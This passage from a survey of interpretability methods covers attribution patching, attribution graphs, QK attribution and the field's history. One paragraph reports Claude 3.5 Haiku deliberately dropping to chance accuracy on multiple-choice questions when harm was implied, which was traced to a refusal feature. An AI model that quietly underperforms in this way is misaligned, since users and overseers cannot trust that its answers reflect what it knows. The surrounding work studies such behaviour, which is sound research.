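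That gap may be due as much to the scoring as to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-based pipeline to find a circuit of only about 100 neurons that was enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard agreement benchmark.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used relevance patching to choose candidate neurons in Pythia-1B before testing them causally. Of the top 50 neurons by relevance patching, 44 were also in the top 50 by integrated gradients, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings. This agreement supports the choice of candidates, but a neuron that relevance patching scored too low would have had little chance of reaching the final circuit.

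Li and Subramani, by contrast, found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two methods' scores for attention heads and MLP layers. The two studies used different forms of integrated gradients, which may explain part of the disagreement. In the Pythia study, only the MLP activation moved between its two values while the rest of the run stayed fixed. Li and Subramani moved the model's input from one prompt to the other, which changed every activation at once.

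### Good estimates and good circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compare methods by the circuits they produce. Each method ranks a model's connections, and the benchmark builds circuits of different sizes from the top of the ranking. Everything outside a circuit C takes its value from a second prompt. If m is the logit difference, the circuit's faithfulness f and the method's overall score are

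$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1\left|1-f(C_k)\right|dk$$

where N is the full model, ∅ is the model with everything replaced, and C_k contains a share k of the connections. A score of 0 is best, because it means that even the smallest circuits behave like the full model.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
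|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow to run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Integrated gradients over the input did best on average across the benchmark, although plain edge attribution patching matched or beat it on several tasks. Surprisingly, exact patching did far worse in Qwen-2.5 than the methods that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it was slow, which could explain some of the difference. They also point out that it tests connections one at a time, while a circuit leaves out thousands at once. Even perfect estimates of single patches would have this second problem.

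Edin and colleagues address this problem. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Blocking attention to either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Blocking both lowers the output to 0. The gradient of the output with respect to each attention score is zero. That is correct for blocking either position alone, but it would lead a researcher to leave both out of the circuit.

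GIM evens out the attention weights during the backward pass, so that the gradient behaves more as if several scores had changed together. It also uses two rules from LRP, which treat the normalisation scale as constant and halve the gradient at products. When it came out, GIM had the best results on the benchmark's circuit track.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, then tested how well GIM predicts the effects of single patches. It did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The two results are compatible. In the three-position example, a score of zero is correct for a single patch but misleading for building a circuit, so no single score can serve both purposes.

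### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang also looked at why attribution patching errs. If δ is the change in an activation, the largest part of the error is usually

$$E(n)-\hat{E}(n)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T}H\delta$$

where H, the Hessian, records how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes. They traced most of this curvature to the later network rather than to the component receiving the patch. Correcting a neuron's estimate with the curvature of its own activation function gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

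They computed the full term instead, either once or in five smaller steps. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five components with the largest true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |
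| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 71.4 |

In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot. On factual recall, errors stayed high with every method, perhaps because the second prompt contained a random token, a much cruder change than swapping two names. Zhang and Wang did not test AtP\* or relevance patching, which score components at a different level of detail.

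By their own count, one correction takes two backward passes for each head and prompt, while patching the head exactly takes one forward pass. A researcher with a short list of doubtful heads seems to have little reason to use the correction instead of patching them.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang's next paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), does use exact patches. They noticed that on a given prompt, the errors for many neurons have the same sign. They patched 256 neurons in each layer exactly. Some were the neurons with the largest estimates. The others were a sample from across the whole range of estimates, and they used the median error in that sample to correct the estimate for every neuron they had not patched.

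In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this correction lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it lowered the error by 14% to 18%. The sample had to be representative, because a correction based on the largest estimates alone nearly doubled the error on two of the three Gemma tasks. But both approaches identified the ten most important neurons almost perfectly, so a researcher who only wants candidates for further study gains little from the correction.

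Zhang and colleagues also tried learning a separate correction for each attention head from earlier prompts of the same task. For factual completions, this reduced the error in the heads' estimated average effects by 75% to 79%, without any exact patches on the new prompts. For the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%, probably because they had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and its errors on those prompts did not reliably predict its errors on others.

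## Attribution graphs

Attribution patching ranks a model's heads or neurons by their effect on the answer, but it doesn't show what each one computes or what it passes to later ones. An attribution graph attempts to show both for a single prompt. Most of its nodes are features (directions that often match a human concept), and each edge measures how much one active feature adds to another later in the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the best-known version at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and described it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They used it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

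### Replacing the MLPs

An MLP's neurons make poor nodes for such a graph because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts, perhaps because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a separate network, called a transcoder, to predict an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder's units, which are the features, far outnumber the MLP's neurons, and the training keeps nearly all of them inactive on any given token.

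Their cross-layer transcoder covers the whole model at once. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here x is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual MLP outputs, plus a penalty for active features.

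The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter version of the open model Gemma 2 takes about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip.

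Swapping all of a model's MLPs for the transcoder gives a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model that predicts a different token half the time can't be used directly to explain the original's predictions.

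### A linear copy for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy separately for each prompt. They add a fixed error term to each predicted MLP output to supply whatever the transcoder missed, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. This local replacement model reproduces all of the original's activations and logits exactly. Because the corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the copy reaches the answer by the same steps. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, adds that the match holds only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

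With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold at which each feature turns on. Up to that threshold, one feature's effect on another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\left(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{T}J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\,W_{\mathrm{enc},t}$$

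To calculate the edge from s to t, the method uses the matrix J to carry the vector that s writes at each layer along every route of attention heads and residual connections to the place where t reads. It then measures how far the vector points in the direction that t responds to, adds up the layers, and multiplies by the activation of s. If s has an activation of 3 and each unit of it adds 0.4 to t's input, the edge is 1.2. All the edges into t add up to its total input.

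An ordinary transcoder writes to only one layer, so the sum has one term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses these simpler transcoders to build graphs for Gemma-3-4b, which takes images as well as text.

The graph also has nodes for the input tokens, the output logits and the error terms. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method does not explain where the errors came from.

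Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented organisation. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. All three have positive edges to "say D_" features, which raise the scores of continuations beginning with D. "Analytics" and "Group" start similar paths for their own initials, and the paths lead to a "say DAG" feature and the logit for "DAG". The researchers wrote the labels by hand and grouped similar features into what they call supernodes.

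The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where attention heads attend, which the graph can't show because it holds attention patterns fixed.

Attribution graphs freeze attention, an idea credited to Elhage and colleagues' work on small transformers, but CP-LRP also freezes attention and normalisation to make heatmaps. An edge weight in a graph is gradient × input with both frozen, calculated between two features instead of between a token and a logit. Both methods therefore miss the effect a word has by redirecting a head's attention. This makes one score too low in a heatmap and can remove a whole step of the explanation from a graph.

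### Choosing which nodes to show

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If A now stands for the table of these weights, the influence of every node on every other is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on, with each path contributing the product of its weights. Attention rollout sums over paths in nearly the same way, but differs mainly in what the weights connect and how the researcher gets them. Rollout averages the heads and uses a guess for the residual connection's share, whereas the weight of an edge between features depends on what each head copies and whether the target feature responds to it.

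However, the pruning score, like rollout, does not distinguish positive from negative contributions. Suppose the logit for "DAG" receives 6 from one feature and −2 from another, for a total of 4. "Digital" supplies half the input of the first feature and all the input of the second, so its net contribution is 3 − 2 = 1, a quarter of the total. Removing the signs gives the two features weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the influence of "Digital" becomes 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625.

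Ignoring sign in the score does less harm in an attribution graph than in a heatmap, because the score only determines which nodes and edges appear, and the remaining edges keep their signs. A large score still doesn't show that a node or edge supports the answer.

By default, the method keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and describe them as arbitrary.

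### Testing a graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers get causal evidence by changing features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They pick a group of features, change their activations, insert the resulting MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, and then run the later layers with the attention patterns still frozen.

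In the acronym example, reversing the sign of the "Digital" or "Analytics" features weakened the features for the matching initial. Either change also weakened the group labelled "say DA_", as the graph predicted. Reversing "say _A" had little effect on the answer until the researchers made the change five times as strong.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the sum 36 + 59 in Haiku. The graph had separate paths for the last digit of the answer and for its approximate size. When they suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still correct, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment is stronger evidence for two separate paths than for any exact account of how they combine.

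Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. Once attention is frozen, a direct edge from s to t is a fixed linear effect, so weakening s will almost automatically weaken t. Ameisen and colleagues say that such edges are "nearly forced" to pass, and that the informative part is the effect further along, when s affects something else through t. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, and they often had to push features well below zero, instead of switching them off, to change the answer. The successful tests therefore support the direction of the main effects more than their size.

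In a more systematic test, researchers switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence scores was 0.72, which is good evidence that the scores identify features that affect one another. Both quantities were unsigned, so the correlation does not show whether the graph gets the direction of an effect right. Influence over all paths also predicted the effect on the output better than direct edges alone did. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) later reported that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer a model's behaviour.

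Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the original model and its local replacement, then compared how their internal states responded. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers, and differences in the size of the response grew faster with larger transcoders. A link between features a few layers apart is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of links.

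This comparison kept attention frozen in both the original and replacement models. In the ordinary model, a change can also shift attention, so a prediction confirmed here might fail when attention is not frozen.

### Steps that a graph can miss

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output without computing it the same way. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with one transcoder per layer had a path through seven Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph lost this interaction. If the interaction exists in the original model, the more readable graph is less faithful to it.

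Error nodes cause more obvious gaps. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to anything in the request. They suggest the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where strange inputs are often the ones that most need explaining.

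The graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names switch off, so an answer about Michael Jordan partly depends on features absent from its graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the Jordan prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". The researcher must choose a useful second prompt, as in activation patching.

### Why "Aunt" led to "Sally"

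The drawback of freezing attention is clearest on a prompt that a two-layer model can handle. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph had strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally" to the "Sally" logit, but it did not show why any head attended there. Elhage and colleagues had already explained this kind of copying with induction heads, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could be seen as a step backwards.

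One obstacle was that attention behaviours don't divide neatly among heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features for attention layers. Restricting each feature to a single head usually required two to four times as many active features for the same error. Most of their methods also reused the original attention patterns, so those methods could describe what moved between positions but not explain why.

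Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the question directly. Before the softmax, an attention score depends on the product of what is at the receiving position and what is at the position it might attend to. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the score splits into pairs:

$$x_q^{T}W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\;u_i^{T}W_{QK}\,v_j+\text{bias and error terms}$$

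The features at the receiving (query) position have activations a and directions u, and those at the other (key) position have activations b and directions v. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, which Kamath and colleagues call a QK attribution. Anthropic's attention-head viewer, *headvis*, can also split individual attention weights into feature pairs.

A researcher also needs to know which heads to examine. Head loadings divide an edge among the heads that carry it, according to how much each head attends to the source and how well the information it copies matches the target feature. Computing these loadings is impractical when the features are many layers apart, because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder at every layer to break the residual stream into features,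 so that each edge crosses just one layer. With this method, edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may apply only to the particular prompt.

For the "Sally" prompt, these tools showed two steps. At the first "Sally", several heads attend to "Aunt" because features for first names match features for titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These heads activate a feature at "Sally" that indicates the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", another set of heads attends back to "Sally", partly because "Sally" is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

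Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. They left them in place everywhere else, including in what the heads copied. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is much better evidence than the original edge from "Sally" to "Sally", because it shows that the copying depended on the attention calculation using these features.

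They suspect they had to change so many heads because other heads compensated, as in the Hydra effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

Competition among positions is harder to deal with. QK attributions explain a position's score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of other positions. If there is only one other position, a score of 2 gives a weight of 0.88 when the other scores 0, but 0.5 when it also scores 2. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions for every position, including negative attributions, but they have to find the important negative ones by inspection.

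### Correct answers and wrong ones

Freezing attention left even more out of the graph for a multiple-choice question. Haiku answered B to a question about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original graph mostly traced this answer back to the "B" in the question. The QK attributions showed heads attending to the tokens of option B because of "correct answer" features there, and attending more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by weakening those features at B and adding them at A or C, which changed the model's answer. They couldn't explain in detail how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

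They also found a case in which the information was carried by which heads attended. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they clashed, a difference that a graph adding all the heads together can't show. They found no clear evidence that the model retrieves the banana's colour and compares it with the colour in the question.

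When Kamath and colleagues replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from the first set to the second and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Kamath and colleagues regard this as preliminary and don't yet know how many kinds of error the heads can detect.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applied the method to a behaviour more directly relevant to safety. Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions in a test set correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when a statement before each question implied that the user would do harm with the answer. Harm-detecting features on the key side interacted with refusal features on the query side to lower attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature, which the attention analysis had identified,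 raised accuracy to 93%, establishing that this feature was responsible for most of the errors.

### Tracing without a replacement model

Some researchers have extended the replacement approach to attention. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for interpretability tools, announced a version from the group OpenMOSS that combines trained substitutes for attention layers with QK tracing. Others have tried to avoid training any substitutes.

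Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start from a head's QK matrix and split it into simple directions, as Franco and Crovella had done earlier. Their method, ACC++, takes one attention weight at a time:

1. Split the residual stream at the receiving position into the outputs of earlier components.
2. Split each output again along the directions of the QK matrix. Each piece is a possible signal.
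3. Estimate how much each signal raises the attention weight, using integrated gradients so that competition from other positions counts.
4. Remove the strongest signals one by one until the weight falls below a threshold.
5. Do the same at the position the head attends to, then repeat the process for the heads that sent the signals.

The whole trace takes one run of the model and no second prompt. Franco and colleagues compared ACC++ with its predecessor, ACC, on the task with Mary and John. They also had a language model describe each signal from examples. They counted a description as reliable if it fit the signal's strongest examples significantly better than random ones.

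| Model | Nodes, ACC → ACC++ | Edges, ACC → ACC++ | Signals with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 → 85 | 639 → 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 → 76 | 354 → 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 → 87 | 7,086 → 215 | 31% |

The circuits are much smaller, but the largest model had the lowest share of describable signals. This is discouraging for using the method on even larger models, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

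Because ACC++ traces each prompt separately, it can show how circuits vary between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the traces formed two clusters according to which name came first. Given "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", one name mover head attended to "Kelly" because of a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name came first, the same head received more general signals about repeated structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depended more on the wording of the sentence. An average circuit for the task can therefore include the right head without showing that it attends to the name for two different reasons.

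ACC++ identifies what would lower an attention weight, which is narrower than identifying what would change the model's answer. Franco and colleagues separately removed groups of signals from the running model and found that this often had a measurable effect on the task. ACC++ also traces signals back only as far as an MLP, not to what made the MLP produce them. Attribution graphs, by contrast, follow computation through the MLPs but hold attention fixed, so they don't explain the attention weights.

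*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) starts with a concept that the researcher chooses. The method compares queries with keys that match them on that concept and with keys that don't, keeping everything else the same. The difference between the two sets of query-key products isolates the directions that represent the concept. In a small model with two known hidden variables, swapping both variables along these directions moved all the attention from one position to another. The method doesn't need a trained dictionary, but it can only find concepts that someone has thought to test.

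### A backward division of credit

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that uses neither interventions nor trained substitutes. UNPACK treats attention and MLPs as two versions of the same operation, which selects stored values and adds them up. It starts with each component's contribution to the answer's logit and divides this credit among the earlier components that supplied the values or affected the selection. It repeats this until all the credit reaches the input tokens. Every path has a sign and a label showing whether it entered each head through the query, key or value.

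On 100 sentences of the task with Mary and John, the best version of UNPACK gave the most credit to the correct name 97% of the time in GPT-2 small. The figure was 100% in four Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and 76% in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

Ranking the correct name first is an easy test for an attribution method, because the model has to copy that name from somewhere. Chen and colleagues therefore traced the score of the wrong name, which appears twice. In GPT-2 small, the first mention received 22.2% of the positive credit and the second only 7.3%, close to the 8.7% for an unrelated name in the same position. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the model uses the second mention to suppress the repeated name.

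Chen and colleagues also checked the connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. The expected heads were among the 100 strongest sources in at least 95% of the traces. But the rankings included only the type of input that Wang and colleagues had already identified for each connection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without this filter, MLPs and early heads accumulate large scores simply because so many paths run through them.

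UNPACK works much like relevance propagation, and it also needs a rule for dividing credit among inputs that act jointly. Its rule gives a third each to queries, keys and values, which is a convention, like AttnLRP's equal split between attention weights and values. The choice matters a lot, because versions that followed only the keys ranked the correct name first in at most 21% of sentences. Chen and colleagues say that their method describes the computation on one input and doesn't measure what would happen if something changed. Its paths still need testing by intervention, as the edges of an attribution graph do.

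### Neurons as nodes

The most direct alternative to a transcoder is to use the model's own neurons. *ADAG* (2026) uses the tracing method of Arora and colleagues to build attribution graphs from MLP neurons, then groups the neurons and describes each group automatically. Its replacement model changes only the original model's backward pass, so there is no reconstruction error.

Whether people can understand such a graph depends on how clear the neurons are. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features beat neurons on all their measures, including how well a language model could interpret them. A more recent essay, reported by the Hindustan Times in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, was more favourable to neurons. In the October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, used modern AI tools and estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons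 in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. In 2023, Cammarata had managed to interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but warns against comparing the early and recent figures directly. In the Hindustan Times article, Neel Nanda cautioned that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since neurons can have other effects in combination. Clearer neurons would remove one reason for training transcoders but wouldn't explain why a head attends where it does.

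Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months, including monitoring models' internal activations and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Investigating unwanted behaviour often depends on finding what a model was representing when it acted, or which part of the context drove its decision. The study of harmful multiple-choice questions answered one such question by finding a single feature and suppressing it.

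## Why researchers changed methods

Researchers moved from attention maps to causal patching partly because those who made patching popular wanted to know which algorithm a model runs, which a heatmap can't show. Many of them also came from outside the community that had developed attention maps. Kadem and Zheng instead explain the move to interventions as a response to evidence. They say researchers learned in 2019 that attention weights could mislead, and so began removing attention heads to see what a model did without them. There is some truth in this, but there is better evidence for the other two explanations.

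### The order of events

Kadem and Zheng write that Jacovi and Goldberg turned faithfulness into testable criteria, and that Michel and colleagues applied these ideas by removing attention heads. But Michel and colleagues published in 2019, and Jacovi and Goldberg in 2020. Researchers were also changing models' activations before the dispute over attention began. Mueller and colleagues date the first experiments of this kind to 2017 and 2018. In one, researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations, and used the probe's gradients to alter those activations.

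Patching also did not replace rollout. Abnar and Zuidema published rollout in 2020, the same year that Vig and colleagues intervened on neurons and heads in GPT-2. The test in which rollout did worse than raw attention on most measures came out in 2022, after Elhage and colleagues had published their framework for circuits. That result may have given researchers a reason not to take up heatmaps later, but it came too late to have started the change.

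Probes may have done more than heatmaps to prompt the change. A probe can find a property in a model's activations that the model never uses, and Mueller and colleagues think this problem probably pushed researchers towards causal methods. In their history, they describe heatmaps over input pixels as an earlier stage, from the first half of the 2010s, and don't mention attention rollout or relevance propagation. Kadem and Zheng don't discuss either method in their account of the attention debate.

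The evidence against heatmaps probably mattered more in computer vision, where the term "mechanistic interpretability" began. Chris Olah introduced it in the Circuits thread, a series of posts that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 and 2021. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report that Olah has confirmed more than once that the term was meant to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which produce heatmaps over an image. They count the original LRP paper among the saliency methods, so circuit research did define itself partly against relevance propagation. Saliency was then the dominant way to interpret image models, and a run of papers had raised doubts about it. Saphra and Wiegreffe present these doubts as background but don't quote Olah giving them as his reason for the distinction.

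### A different question

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the largest difference between their work and earlier studies of attention heads was "a matter of goals". They wanted an end-to-end account of the mechanism, while the earlier studies described attention patterns. This is good evidence of their reasons because they wrote it at the time, before anyone had an account of the field's history to defend.

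*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* accepts the criticism of treating attention weights as a measure of importance, but it doesn't reject attention maps. It offers its framework as a guide to when that reading goes wrong. It argues that a head's attention pattern can be read directly when the head acts alone, but often can't be when the head depends on other heads.

Elhage and colleagues also predicted that gradient-based heatmaps would suffer from saturated attention, a problem that Kramár and colleagues later corrected in attribution patching. When an induction head attends strongly to one token, such a heatmap could hide the role of the token before it, which led the head there. But Elhage and colleagues made this prediction in passing and didn't test it. Their discussion of attention's critics also leaves out rollout and relevance propagation, and they didn't test any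 of these methods against circuit analysis.

Mueller and colleagues similarly say that researchers used to look for the kinds of input a model responds to, but now try to find where in the network, and how, the model turns an input into its behaviour.

The 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, also included an analysis of every weight and activation in a small network to find the rule it had learned. Mueller and colleagues call this arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study. Networks later grew too large for such analysis, and researchers turned to heatmaps and other visualisations partly because these were fast and worked on networks of any size.

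Some researchers kept working on heatmaps after others adopted causal patching. Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP in 2024, Bakish and colleagues extended it in 2025, and a 2026 study of industrial inspection still applied rollout to a vision transformer. This fits a split between groups with different questions better than it fits a general conclusion that heatmaps had failed.

### Two research communities

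Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the older community to around 2016, when researchers in natural language processing (NLP) began publishing analyses of what neural networks had learned about grammar. The community held its first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. Its members used attention maps, probes and studies of single neurons, and the 2019 dispute over attention was between them.

The newer community grew out of AI alignment. Many of its members came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because they believed language models posed an existential risk that understanding the models better could reduce. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

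The two groups often didn't read each other's work. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability start their reading lists on language models in 2021 or 2022. Someone who learned the subject from these guides would probably have met circuits and patching first. They might never have had a reason to try rollout, and so would have had no earlier method to abandon.

NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools. Nanda, for example, credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Vig's and Geiger's groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Vig's co-author Yonatan Belinkov was a founder of BlackboxNLP. Vig had released a tool for displaying attention patterns in 2019, so at least one researcher went from drawing attention maps to intervening on attention within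 about a year. The arrival of alignment researchers therefore explains how patching became a standard method, but it doesn't explain the method's origin.

Money and prestige helped mechanistic interpretability spread. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, gave millions of dollars in grants for it. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that many NLP researchers adopted the label because students and funders were looking for it. They find that people use the label in four ways: for papers that identify causal mechanisms inside a network, for papers that examine a network's internals in any way, for papers by members of the alignment community, and for any paper about interpretability.

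Some of the apparent growth in mechanistic work came from a change of name, which makes Kadem and Zheng's "paradigm shift" harder to assess. The change of method was also incomplete. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed in 2024 that mechanistic research rarely mentioned causality, and Mueller and colleagues class sparse autoencoders, one of its most popular tools, as correlational. Circuit researchers still published attention patterns as heatmaps, though they more often backed them with interventions. They also returned to gradient-based attribution, and relevance patching later adopted the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

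Saphra and Wiegreffe were not neutral observers, since both had published in the older tradition and Wiegreffe co-wrote one of the 2019 papers on attention. They admit that their history depends on events barely two years old. In their histories, neither they nor Mueller and colleagues count how many researchers gave up heatmaps and how many never used them. Those counts would best show whether researchers changed their minds or different people entered the field.

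*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, gives a friendlier account, in which both communities shared the goal of AI safety and their clash led to a productive exchange. The exchange did happen, but the survey seems to overstate the shared goal. Saphra and Wiegreffe name scientific curiosity and social responsibility as motives in both communities, but connect concern about catastrophic risk mainly with the newer community.

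### Models and tools

Patching requires access to a model's internals and software that can change its activations. Mueller and colleagues write that from 2012 onwards, researchers increasingly studied a few large pretrained models instead of building a new one for each study. GPT-2 small became a common test case, so Zhang and Nanda could recheck the attention heads that Wang and colleagues had found. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic built a tool called Garcon that gave them access to the activations of a model of any size, and they described it as crucial to their work.

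Better tools made patching possible for more people, but exact patching still took more compute than a heatmap. Mueller and colleagues point out that rapid growth in model size made causal methods much harder to use just as they were becoming popular. Researchers must therefore have had a reason other than convenience to switch from heatmaps.

### What alignment researchers wanted from an explanation

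Many researchers were motivated by safety. Elhage and colleagues compared their aim to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this would help explain current safety problems and perhaps even anticipate those of powerful models not yet built. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists similar uses, including monitoring models for unsafe reasoning, controlling their behaviour and predicting what they will do in new situations.

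Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. The model may have represented the request as toxic, or it may have reacted to something that often accompanies toxic text, such as the name of a demographic group. The first kind of refusal is much more likely to generalize safely to new requests.

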